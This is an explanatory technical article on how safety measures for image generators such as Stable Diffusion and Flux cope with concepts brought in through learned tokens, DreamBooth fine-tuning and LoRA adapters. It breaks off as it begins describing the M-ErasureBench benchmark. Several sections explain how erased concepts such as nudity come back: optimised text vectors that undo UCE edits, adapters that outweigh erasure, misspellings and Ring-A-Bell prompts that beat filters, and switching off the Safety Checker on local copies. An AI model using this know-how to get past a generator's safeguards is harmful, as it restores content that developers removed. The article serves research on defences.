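# How safety filters for image generators handle learned concept embeddings and personalised weights

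## How a concept reaches an image generator and where safety measures act

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion is the best-known family of these models whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developers trained it on a very large number of captioned images from the web. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) observe in *SPQR* that models of this kind can memorise and reproduce harmful or copyrighted training material. Developers and researchers have responded with safety measures that target particular concepts. A concept is anything a model can depict, such as an object, a style, a person or a kind of unsafe content.

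People can also bring a concept into a generator without typing its name. Personalisation teaches a generator a new subject or style from a few example images and produces a file containing either a vector that works like a new word or a change to the model's weights. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, point out that text-based safety methods don't account for such learned vectors. The reason is where in the model's sequence of steps each kind of input enters and each safety measure acts.

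### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps the visually important detail, and can turn a latent back into a picture. At a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A separate network, the denoiser, generates images as latents, which takes far less computation than working on pixels.

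A tokeniser splits a prompt such as "a teapot on a beach" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table replaces each number with a vector called the token's embedding, which is the same in every prompt. A text encoder then turns these embeddings into one vector per position. Each of these vectors reflects the words around it, so the encoder's output for "teapot" varies with the sentence. In the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that places matching pictures and captions close together in one space of vectors.

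Generation starts from a latent of random noise. At each step, the denoiser receives the noisy latent, the step number and the text encoder's output, and predicts the noise. The sampling procedure removes part of that noise and passes the cleaner latent to the next step. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder produces the picture in a single pass.

The denoiser acquires this skill from examples with a known answer. Training takes a picture $x$ with a caption $y$, compresses the picture to its latent $\mathcal{E}(x)$, adds noise $\epsilon$ of a strength that depends on the step $t$, and penalises the squared error of the denoiser's guess:

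$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)) \big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser. The personalisation methods described below use almost the same squared error but differ in which parameters they train.

The text steers the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Rombach and colleagues define them as

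$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau_\theta(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau_\theta(y).$$

The queries $Q$ come from the denoiser's internal representation $\varphi(z_t)$ of the half-formed image, with one query for each place in the grid. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is a fixed size used to keep the scores in range. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each place matches each token. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and each place receives a mixture of the values in those proportions. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the keys as guiding where a concept appears and the values as determining what it looks like there. In the example, a patch in the middle of the grid might give most of its weight to "teapot", while the patches around it give more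 weight to "beach".

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply whatever vectors they receive, and the layer has no record of whether a vector began as a dictionary word. Alam and colleagues add that unsafe meaning in the text vectors can pass through this layer into the picture, and that biased correlations from the training data can produce an unsafe picture even from a harmless prompt. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 replace the original denoising network, a U-Net, with a transformer, but they still generate pictures by removing noise, guided by encoded text.

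### One teapot by three routes

A user who wants a picture of their own teapot, with its unusual hand-painted pattern, on a beach can describe it in the prompt. This leaves the model unchanged, and anyone can read the whole request in the text. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) showed annotators four images of an object and asked for captions that would let an artist recreate it, some of at most 12 words and some of at most 30. Images generated from these captions captured the prominent features but lost finer ones, such as a teapot's colour pattern.

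Gal and colleagues proposed textual inversion as an alternative. The user supplies three to five images of the teapot and picks a placeholder string, $S_*$, to stand for it. The method then adds one entry to the lookup table and searches for the vector $v_*$ that belongs there:

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v} L(v),\qquad L(v)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y_v)\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

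This is the training loss from above, with $y_v$ for a caption $y$ in which the placeholder carries the vector $v$. The pictures $x$ now come only from the user's small set, and the captions $y$ are neutral sentences such as "A photo of $S_*$". The text encoder and the denoiser stay frozen, and the search adjusts only $v$ until the model can reproduce the teapot in the user's pictures from captions that contain the placeholder. Afterwards the user can write "$S_*$ on a beach" or "an oil painting of $S_*$", and the encoder processes $v$ like the vector of any other word. The vector and its name together are called a learned token.

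The name carries no information, since the user chose it and any other string would work as well. The vector can lie anywhere in a continuous space, including between the scattered points that dictionary words occupy. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) stress in *DreamBooth* that the method is limited because a learned token can draw out only what the frozen model can express.

DreamBooth, their own method, removes that limit by changing the model's weights. It labels every picture of the subject "a V teapot", where V stands for a rare token to which the model attaches little prior meaning. The class noun "teapot" lets the model use what it already has on teapots in general. Ruiz and colleagues got the most faithful results when they fine-tuned all layers, but this brought a side effect that they call language drift: the model slowly forgets how to draw other members of the class, until every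 teapot starts to look like the user's. Their loss therefore has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\big\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\,c)-x\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,w_{t'}\big\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_{t'}x_{pr}+\sigma_{t'}\epsilon',\,c_{pr})-x_{pr}\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

In this notation the network $\hat{x}_\theta$ predicts the clean picture instead of the noise, and $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and $w$ are fixed numbers that set the amount of noise and the weight of each step. The left-hand term trains the model to reconstruct the user's teapot $x$ from the encoded prompt $c$, "a V teapot". The right-hand term, called the prior-preservation term, uses pictures $x_{pr}$ that the original model generated before training from the plain prompt "a teapot". It trains the changing model to keep reproducing those pictures under that prompt, $c_{pr}$, and the factor $\lambda$ sets the term's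 weight. This protects only the class in question, here teapots. Neither term refers to any safety edit already in the weights before fine-tuning.

Changing a model's weights reproduces a subject more faithfully than learning an embedding alone. Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion with textual inversion, using 30 subjects, mostly objects with some pets. Similarity to the real subject, measured with the image model DINO, was 0.668 for DreamBooth and 0.569 for textual inversion, against 0.774 between real photographs of the same subject. In a user study, participants preferred DreamBooth for likeness in 68 per cent of cases and textual inversion in 22 per cent, and were undecided in the rest.

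A fully fine-tuned model is as large as the original, which makes it awkward to store and share. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. They leave a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA,\qquad h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $n_{out}$ rows and $n_{in}$ columns, then $B$ has $n_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{in}$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly as it did before training.

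*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) states that a low-rank update to one layer has $r(n_{in}+n_{out})$ trainable numbers in place of $n_{in}\times n_{out}$, and mentions 4,096 as a typical width and 8 as a rank. A square layer of that width holds 16,777,216 weights, while its rank-8 update holds 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. In a narrower layer with 768 inputs and 1,280 outputs, the same rank gives 16,384 numbers against 983,040, about 1.7 per cent.

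An adapter consists of these pairs of matrices, saved for all the layers concerned. A user can load it alongside the base model, or add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and run the merged model at the usual speed. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights, so one base model can work with many adapters in turn. They also say the method does not depend on a particular training objective, so an adapter can be trained with DreamBooth's loss, for example. According to Alam and colleagues, people and companies routinely use adapters on image models for purposes including personalised subjects, styles and specialised domains.

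The formula matters for safety because the extra term $BAx$ applies to every input $x$ that passes through the layer, whatever the prompt contains. An adapter for the teapot may respond mainly to a trigger word, because its training captions had one. But an adapter for a painter's style can shift every picture from the moment the user loads it, even if the prompt doesn't mention the style.

### Where the safety measures act

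The training data is the earliest point at which a developer can intervene. Wei and colleagues report that the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit image-text pairs before training. To apply this kind of filtering to an existing model, the developer must retrain it from scratch. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) states that retraining Stable Diffusion takes over 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and that even this cannot guarantee the model will never produce problematic images. Weng and colleagues note that retraining on filtered data also often lowers image quality.

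Prompt filters act at the moment of use, before the denoiser runs. The simplest match the typed string against a list of words, and others pass the text through a trained classifier. A further kind works on embeddings. In the general form that *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives, the filter has a predefined set $\mathcal{P}$ of unsafe prompts, encodes the user's prompt $p$ with the text encoder $f$, and applies the rule

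$$F(p)=\begin{cases}\text{discard} & \text{if } S\big(f(p),f(p^*)\big)<\tau \text{ for some } p^*\in\mathcal{P},\\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Given the direction of the inequality, $S$ must behave as a distance, so the filter discards any prompt within $\tau$ of a known unsafe one. It can catch a paraphrase that a word list would miss, but it still depends on what its designers put into $\mathcal{P}$.

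Concept erasure changes the trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Most methods do this by fine-tuning or editing the cross-attention layers. Output classifiers act last and check the finished image without using the prompt. Stable Diffusion's classifier, the Safety Checker, replaces flagged images with a black or placeholder image.

The table shows what each safety measure can act on when a concept arrives by each route. Its entries follow from the mechanics above and are not test results.

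| Safety measure | The concept as a word | The concept as a learned token | The concept as a weight change (DreamBooth or adapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | The captioned pictures, before training | None of the user's example images; it limits only what the frozen model can draw | None of the user's example images, which enter the weights after the filtering |
| Prompt filter on strings | The word itself | A placeholder name of the user's choosing | A rare trigger word, perhaps with a class noun; with some adapters, an ordinary prompt |
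| Prompt filter on embeddings | A vector that may lie near known unsafe prompts | The learned vector, provided the filter uses the same enlarged lookup table | The embedding of the prompt, with no trace of a change in the denoiser |
| Concept erasure | Text vectors of the kind for which its designers made the edit | A new vector that had no part in the edit | No separate input to examine; the new training or adapter alters the weights that hold the edit |
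| Output classifier | The finished picture | The finished picture | The finished picture |

The entry for embedding filters and learned tokens depends on whether the filter shares the generator's lookup table. A service may run its filter on a separate copy of the text encoder with the standard dictionary, so the tokeniser breaks the placeholder into ordinary fragments and the filter compares those with its unsafe prompts. If the filter shares the generator's table, it receives the learned vector. Whether that vector lies near the right entry in $\mathcal{P}$ has to be tested, because training optimised it to reproduce pictures, not to be close to any word.

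A string filter works slightly better against DreamBooth than against a learned token, because the usual DreamBooth prompt contains the class noun. A filter that blocks "teapot" would catch "a V teapot". But class nouns are broad, and for a fine-tuned likeness of a real person the noun would be "person" or "man", which no usable filter can block.

### What a check on the finished picture can miss

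The output classifier, in the bottom row of the table, depends less than any other measure on how a concept reached the generator, but it can only flag what its makers defined in advance. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), the Stable Diffusion filter measures how close an image is to 17 predefined sensitive concepts in CLIP's embedding space. NudeNet, which many researchers use, looks for exposed body parts. Q16 covers violence, hate and other inappropriate material more broadly. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that Q16 compares the image's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of precomputed safety prompts. None of these filters has an obvious category for a clothed likeness of a private person or a landscape in a living illustrator's style, which are the kinds of subjects people train tokens and adapters to produce.

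Newer classifiers take their rules as input at run time. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, presents a vision-language model that receives a written policy together with the content and checks the content against each rule. The default policy covers more than 80 fine-grained risks. Its top-level headings don't include artistic style or personal likeness, but an operator could write rules for them. According to the paper, the model may label a risk safe if the active policy leaves it out. When the rules changed at run time, the model's most deliberate mode reached an average accuracy of 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for a general-purpose model of similar type, but about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

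Classifiers have substantial error rates even in the categories they cover. Alam and colleagues combined NudeNet with LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language safety model, and had three people label 250 images across nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood. The combination wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the images that the majority labelled safe and missed 11 per cent of those labelled unsafe. It did worst on violence, where it missed 17 per cent.

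Suppose a generator produces 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are unsafe, and the average error rates from Alam and colleagues hold. The check would stop 89 unsafe pictures and let 11 through, and it would also block 990 harmless ones. An operator can block fewer harmless pictures by raising the threshold for a flag, but the check would then miss more unsafe ones.

Different thresholds also make published figures hard to compare. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* counts NudeNet detections with a confidence of at least 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) requires 0.8, because the detector produces many false alarms at lower values. *KidsNanny* (2026), which presents its own moderation system, re-tested Google's ShieldGemma-2 on the sexual-content images of a public benchmark, UnsafeBench.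 It reports an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 100 per cent is perfect) of 76.68 per cent, while ShieldGemma-2's developers had reported 64.2 per cent. *KidsNanny* suggests that the gap may be due to the threshold, the wording of the instruction to the model or the choice of test images.

A safety classifier trained on photographs can have difficulty with generated images because they differ somewhat from its training data. *UnsafeBench* (2024) assembled 10,000 human-labelled images, some from the web and some from a gallery of AI-generated work, and found that the generated ones were noisier and more complex and that their embeddings formed a separate cluster.

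A model may also have few pictures flagged because it draws badly. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 50 convoluted unsafe prompts from an internet forum, and 80.0 per cent of the pictures were garbled or showed only fragments of text. The figure was 75.5 per cent for harmless rewrites of the same prompts, so the unsafe words were not the main cause. The team labelled the pictures with the Moderation API, which they chose because it agreed best with human labels. Across all the models tested, it classed 99.4 per cent of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. Researchers who judge a safety method by its flag rate also need to measure whether the model still draws what the prompt asks for.

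An output classifier works only if whoever runs the model keeps it on. On a hosted service that is the operator, who can also inspect an uploaded token or adapter before loading it. On a downloaded copy it is the computer's owner, who can disable the Safety Checker because it is a separate component that runs after the image is generated. Prompt filters have the same weakness. Leng and colleagues switched off all external safeguards on seven publicly available models to measure the models alone. An edit to the weights is included in every copy of the model, which is much of the appeal of concept erasure for developers who release their models openly.

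## Why erasure defined on words leaves other inputs uncovered

An erasure edit changes the model's weights, but the developer still has to specify what to remove, nearly always in words. The erasure algorithm then computes the new weights from the text encoder's output for those words. ESD, UCE, RECE and Receler, all from 2023 and 2024, do this in different ways. They are old by the standards of the field, but *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses ESD, UCE and RECE as baselines.

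### Fine-tuning the model away from a word

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs a short description of the concept, such as an artist's name, and no pictures. ESD uses the difference between the denoiser's noise predictions for a prompt and for an empty prompt. This difference is the direction in which the prompt moves the picture. Ordinary generation amplifies it through classifier-free guidance so that the picture follows the prompt more closely, whereas ESD trains the model to move in the opposite direction, away from the described concept.

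Training uses a frozen copy of the original model, with parameters $\theta^*$, and a copy that it changes, with parameters $\theta$. At each step the changing copy produces a partly denoised picture $z_t$ from the description $c$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, with $c$ and with an empty prompt, and ESD combines the two predictions into a target:

$$\epsilon_{target}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]$$

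*FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as the squared error between this target and the prediction of the copy being trained, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$. Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "teapot". At strength $\eta=1$ the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the edited model learns to move away from teapots when the prompt is "teapot".

The target comes from a broader aim. Gandikota and colleagues start from a new distribution over pictures,

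$$P_\theta(x)\propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

in which a picture becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with $c$. Bayes' rule and a gradient then lead to the bracket in the target. But $P_\theta(x)$ on the left covers every picture, whatever the prompt, while the training loss corrects the model's prediction only when the prompt is $c$. Any effect on other prompts is a by-product of shared weights.

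The extent of that by-product depends on which weights ESD trains. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers and removes Van Gogh's style mainly where his name appears in the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers and has a wider effect, which also weakens related styles. The ESD team chose ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention it. They also used it to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, an image classifier then recognised the erased object in 12.6 per cent of pictures and the other nine objects in 63.2 per cent, down from 78.2 per cent in both cases. It still recognised erased churches in 54.2 per cent of pictures, because the edit tended to remove crosses and leave the building.

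The abstract of the ESD paper claims that a user can't bypass the edit even with access to the weights. The claim is fair as a comparison with filters, which such a user can disable. But the experiments behind it used typed prompts on the edited model, without learned tokens or further training.

### Replacing the key and value matrices

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispense with training. Their method, UCE, calculates new weights from a formula in under a minute. It edits only the cross-attention key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The developer supplies a set $E$ of embeddings to erase, a replacement $c_i^*$ for each, and a set $P$ of embeddings to preserve. The replacement for an artist's name might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. In the form that later papers use, UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

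$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{old}c_i^*\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{old}c_j\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W^{old}\rVert_F^2.$$

The first sum makes each erased word produce the output of its replacement. The second keeps the output of preserved words as it was, and the last term penalises any change to the matrix. Setting the derivative to zero and collecting the terms in $W$ gives the solution:

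$$W=W^{old}\Big(\sum_{E}c_i^*c_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2I\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2I\Big)^{-1}$$

The objective appears in the original paper without the final penalty. *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out that the penalty guarantees the inverse exists. A text vector in the early Stable Diffusion models has 768 numbers, so a short list of embeddings can't span the space.

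On the same ten objects, UCE did better than ESD-u. The classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6 per cent of pictures and was 79.8 per cent accurate on the other objects. Image quality stayed good when the team erased 100 artists at once but deteriorated badly at 500.

The formula describes the concept only through the listed embeddings. If a vector lies at right angles to all of them, the sums have no effect on it, the two penalty terms cancel, and the new matrix maps it exactly as the old one did. Even ordinary words can be affected. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a model with "car" erased may still draw jeeps, because editing these matrices doesn't teach the model that a jeep is a car.

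### The condition that erasure tries to meet

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, put the assumption behind these methods into a formula. Let $\mathcal{X}_{target}$ be the set of pictures that show the unwanted concept, and $\mathcal{C}_{target}$ a limited set of prompts at which the developer aims the edit. The erased model, with parameters $\theta$, should satisfy

$$p_\theta(x\in\mathcal{X}_{target}\mid c)=0\quad\text{for all } c\in\mathcal{C}_{target}.$$

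Real edits lower the probability but do not bring it to zero, as the church example shows. Even an edit that met the condition exactly would not cover learned tokens or changed weights. A prompt with a learned token is outside $\mathcal{C}_{target}$, and outside the larger set of written prompts from which Liu and Zhang draw $\mathcal{C}_{target}$, because the token's vector matches no entry in the dictionary. The condition also applies only to one particular $\theta$. DreamBooth replaces $\theta$ and an adapter adds to it, and the condition does not limit what the resulting model generates.

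Liu and Zhang add the proposition that a method hasn't genuinely removed a concept if a small change to the parameters, together with a modified prompt, makes the probability of generating it positive again. This is closer to a definition of removal than to a theorem, since it doesn't establish that such a change exists for any given model. They looked for one by fine-tuning erased models, and the concepts often came back.

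Limiting the condition to prompts is sometimes deliberate. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) follows earlier work in mainly assuming an adversary who controls only the prompt, and it tests access to the text encoder and the weights separately. The prompt-only assumption is reasonable for a hosted service that accepts only typed text, but it fits poorly where users can upload tokens and adapters or run the model on their own computers.

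### A two-dimensional example

A small case shows how an edit can succeed on a word and still leave the old output within reach. Suppose that text vectors have only two numbers and that $W^{old}$ is the identity matrix, so the layer passes on whatever it receives. The erased word has the embedding (1, 0). Its replacement is (0, 1), which is also the only preserved embedding. With $\lambda_1=1$ and a penalty of $\lambda_2=1/9$, the UCE formula gives

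$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1/9&0\\1&10/9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10/9&0\\0&10/9\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The word now produces (0.1, 0.9), which is nine-tenths of the way to the replacement, and the preserved embedding still produces (0, 1). Both results are what the developer wanted. But the matrix also acts on every other vector:

$$W\begin{pmatrix}10\\-9\end{pmatrix}=10\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.9\end{pmatrix}-9\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

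The vector (10, −9) produces exactly the output that the word produced before the edit. No word has that embedding, so testing with typed prompts would never find it, but optimising freely over vectors may.

A smaller penalty moves this vector further away. For $\lambda_2=0.01$ it is (101, −100), and it disappears only when the penalty is zero. The vector (10, −9) is about 13.5 units long, while both words have length 1, and no vector of length 1 can produce more than 0.1 in the first coordinate. Limiting every text vector to the length of an ordinary word would therefore keep the concept in this example almost entirely out of reach.

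A real model differs from the toy in several ways, and not all of them favour the defender. A learned token passes through the text encoder before it reaches cross-attention, so textual inversion can use only vectors the encoder can output, and (10, −9) might not be one of them.

A real model has many cross-attention layers, each with its own matrices, but a vector that cancels UCE's edit in one layer cancels it in all of them. This is because the two bracketed factors in the solution contain only embeddings and penalties, so they are the same in every layer. ESD's training changes each layer differently, and nothing in its design creates such a shortcut.

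A real search can adjust 768 numbers instead of two. Its goal is also looser, because a learned token only has to lead to a recognisable picture of the user's subject, not recreate the word's old output. Algebra alone can't show how often this works in practice, so Weng and colleagues built M-ErasureBench to measure it.

### Searching for the vectors that words miss

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found a counterpart of (10, −9) in a real model. They used UCE to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, after which the word "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures. Then they calculated the vector $c'$ for which the edited matrices come closest to the original matrices' output for the word:

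$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\lVert W_i^{new}c'-W_i^{old}c\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert_2^2$$

The sum runs over all the key and value matrices. With $c'$ as the text input, the erased model produced nude images again. The team passed this vector directly to cross-attention, bypassing the text encoder, so the result confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a learned token could produce the same vector.

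The last term keeps $c'$ short. In the toy example, leaving it out gives exactly (10, −9). With $\lambda=0.1$, the vector shrinks to about (0.54, −0.45) and its output is only (0.05, 0.04). In Stable Diffusion, the shortened vector still brought nude images back, so limiting length protects a real model less than the toy example suggests. The comparison is loose because a real model sums over many matrices, so the same $\lambda$ has less effect there.

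Gong and colleagues use these vectors for defence in a method called RECE. It applies the UCE edit, derives $c'$, erases $c'$ with the UCE formula as if it were another unwanted word, and repeats. It runs three rounds for unsafe content and one for an artist's style, and takes about three seconds. The length limit protects the model's ability to draw unrelated things, which got worse when the team erased vectors without it. They also prove that erasing a vector of zeros would leave unrelated concepts untouched.

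One such round on the toy example, without the length limit, moves the vector that restores the old output from (10, −9) to roughly (−1360, 1361). This makes the example much safer, but a restoring vector still exists. In another test limited to typed prompts, Gong and colleagues measured an improvement on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet found 646 nude body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE, 121 after ESD-u and 66 after RECE.

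Receler, by Huang and colleagues, searches for such vectors during training. It leaves the model's own weights unchanged and inserts a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer, which adds only 0.37 per cent to the size of the denoiser in total. Their training uses ESD's target, but the erasers change the image features that leave the layer, while UCE changes how the text enters it. To limit side effects, Receler uses the original attention maps to mark the part of the picture that responds to the concept's name, and penalises changes outside it.

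Training alternates between the erasers and a set of free vectors, $e_{Adv}$, which it attaches to the concept's embedding $e_c$. While the erasers stay fixed, it adjusts the free vectors to minimise

$$L_{Adv}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,[e_c;e_{Adv}],t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e_c,t)\big\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where $\theta'$ is the model with erasers and $\theta$ the original. A low value means that the combined prompt makes the erased model behave as the original did on the word. Training then fixes the free vectors and improves the erasers against them.

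Of the four methods, Receler comes closest to preparing a model for learned tokens, because $e_{Adv}$ can take values that no word has. Its search is still narrower than a user's, because every adversarial prompt contains the concept's own embedding and $e_{Adv}$ is always optimised to reproduce the original model's response to the word. A user can train a token on a handful of pictures and put it in a prompt that never names the concept. An eraser that works on image features might still detect the concept, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

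The table lists what each method changes and the inputs for which it specifies new behaviour.

| Method | What it changes | Inputs with specified behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention weights | The concept's name or description |
| ESD-u | The denoiser's other weights | The concept's name or description |
| UCE | Key and value matrices | The listed embeddings |
| RECE | Key and value matrices | The listed embeddings and one derived vector per concept in each round |
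| Receler | Small modules after cross-attention | The concept's embedding, alone and with the free vectors found in training |

None of these methods specifies what should happen after someone changes the weights again. In the toy, the whole UCE edit is the difference between the new matrix and the old one:

$$W-W^{old}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.9&0\\0.9&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.9\\0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

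This update is one column times one row, the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1. In the general formula, erasing $n$ embeddings changes each matrix by an update of rank at most $n$. An adapter of ordinary rank is therefore large enough to outweigh the edit. Whether training on someone's teapot photographs would push the adapter in that direction depends on the data.

### Erasure in newer architectures

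ESD, UCE, RECE and Receler were developed on Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which has separate cross-attention layers. Newer models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are transformers trained by flow matching. They predict a velocity, the direction that leads from noise towards a picture, instead of the noise. ESD is easy to adapt to these models because its formula works just as well with velocities.

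According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE suits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 lack the cross-attention modules of earlier models, so Ziv and Sharif apply the edit to the first layers that bring the text into the model.

EraseAnything removes concepts from Flux, and *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video. Flux's dual-stream design gives text and image tokens separate weights and lets them exchange information through attention. EraseAnything trains a LoRA adapter with the velocity form of ESD's loss and adds a penalty on attention. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes this penalty as suppressing activations at the positions of the target concept's tokens. That ties the penalty to the tokens of the concept's name, which would not include a user's placeholder.

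Choosing which concepts to preserve also becomes harder. Flux uses a text encoder called T5, whose embeddings reflect the whole sentence, so similarity between embeddings is a poor guide to which concepts are unrelated. Fan and colleagues instead use a large language model to choose the concepts to preserve.

Single-stream transformers are a bigger departure. Z-Image, the main example in Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, joins image tokens and text tokens into one sequence and processes both with the same matrices. For the keys, this means

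$$K=\begin{pmatrix}H_{img}\\H_{txt}\end{pmatrix}W_K=\begin{pmatrix}H_{img}W_K\\H_{txt}W_K\end{pmatrix},$$

where $H_{img}$ and $H_{txt}$ hold the vectors for the image and text tokens. The queries and values have the same structure. In the older Stable Diffusion models $W_K$ receives only text, so an editor can change what a word does without changing how parts of the picture relate to each other. In Z-Image any change to $W_K$ affects both. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned these shared matrices directly with existing erasure methods, the output collapsed into noise.

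Another, simpler fix was to find the concept's token in the prompt and set the attention to it to zero. A slight misspelling was enough to defeat this. Prompts composed by Ring-A-Bell, an adversarial prompting tool, still produced nudity in 82.81 per cent of cases, compared with 92.63 per cent for the unedited model.

Z-Erase changes the weights, but only for text tokens. It adds a low-rank update $\Delta W$ behind a gate:

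$$H'=HW+S_TH\,\Delta W$$

The matrix $S_T$ contains a one for each text token and a zero for each image token. Text tokens therefore pass through $W+\Delta W$, while image tokens still pass through the original $W$. Training combines an ESD-style loss, a penalty on attention to the concept's words and a preservation loss for unrelated concepts. Each step may worsen the preservation loss only within a small tolerance.

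On I2P, Z-Erase reduced NudeNet's nudity detections from 649 to 161, and the Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded against it in 24.91 per cent of cases. UCE, which the team had adapted to Z-Image, reduced detections to a similar 157 but damaged the model. Its CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from the original model's 31.47 to 21.66, while Z-Erase scored 31.25.

An edit may also work less well on a faster version of the same model. Many developers now release distilled models, which generate a picture in one to four steps instead of dozens. Ziv and Sharif found that existing erasure methods were markedly weaker on these models. On FLUX Schnell, a distilled model, the existing methods they tested left at least 16.1 per cent of pictures unsafe, while DICE, the method they designed for such models, left 4.6 per cent.

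These newer designs edit different parts of the model, but they still use words to define what to erase. In Z-Erase, a learned token would pass through $W+\Delta W$ like any other text token, but $\Delta W$ was trained on a list of named concepts. The gate that prevents collapse also leaves the weights that process image tokens unchanged.

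## M-ErasureBench: erased models tested with learned tokens

Pham, Marshall and colleagues found in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) that learned embeddings can bring back concepts a developer has erased. M-ErasureBench measures how often this happens and compares the rate with that for typed prompts on the same erased models. Weng and colleagues released it in December 2025 and presented it at WACV, a computer vision conference, in March 2026. NeurIPS lists an earlier account of the same work as *Multimodal Robustness Benchmark for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, so the two are not independent results.

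### Design and scores

M-ErasureBench tests the erasure methods ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts to erase are the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has five short prompts, such as "A photo of" or "A painting of" followed by the class name, and each prompt is run from 30 random starting points, giving 150 pictures per class and 1,500 per method.

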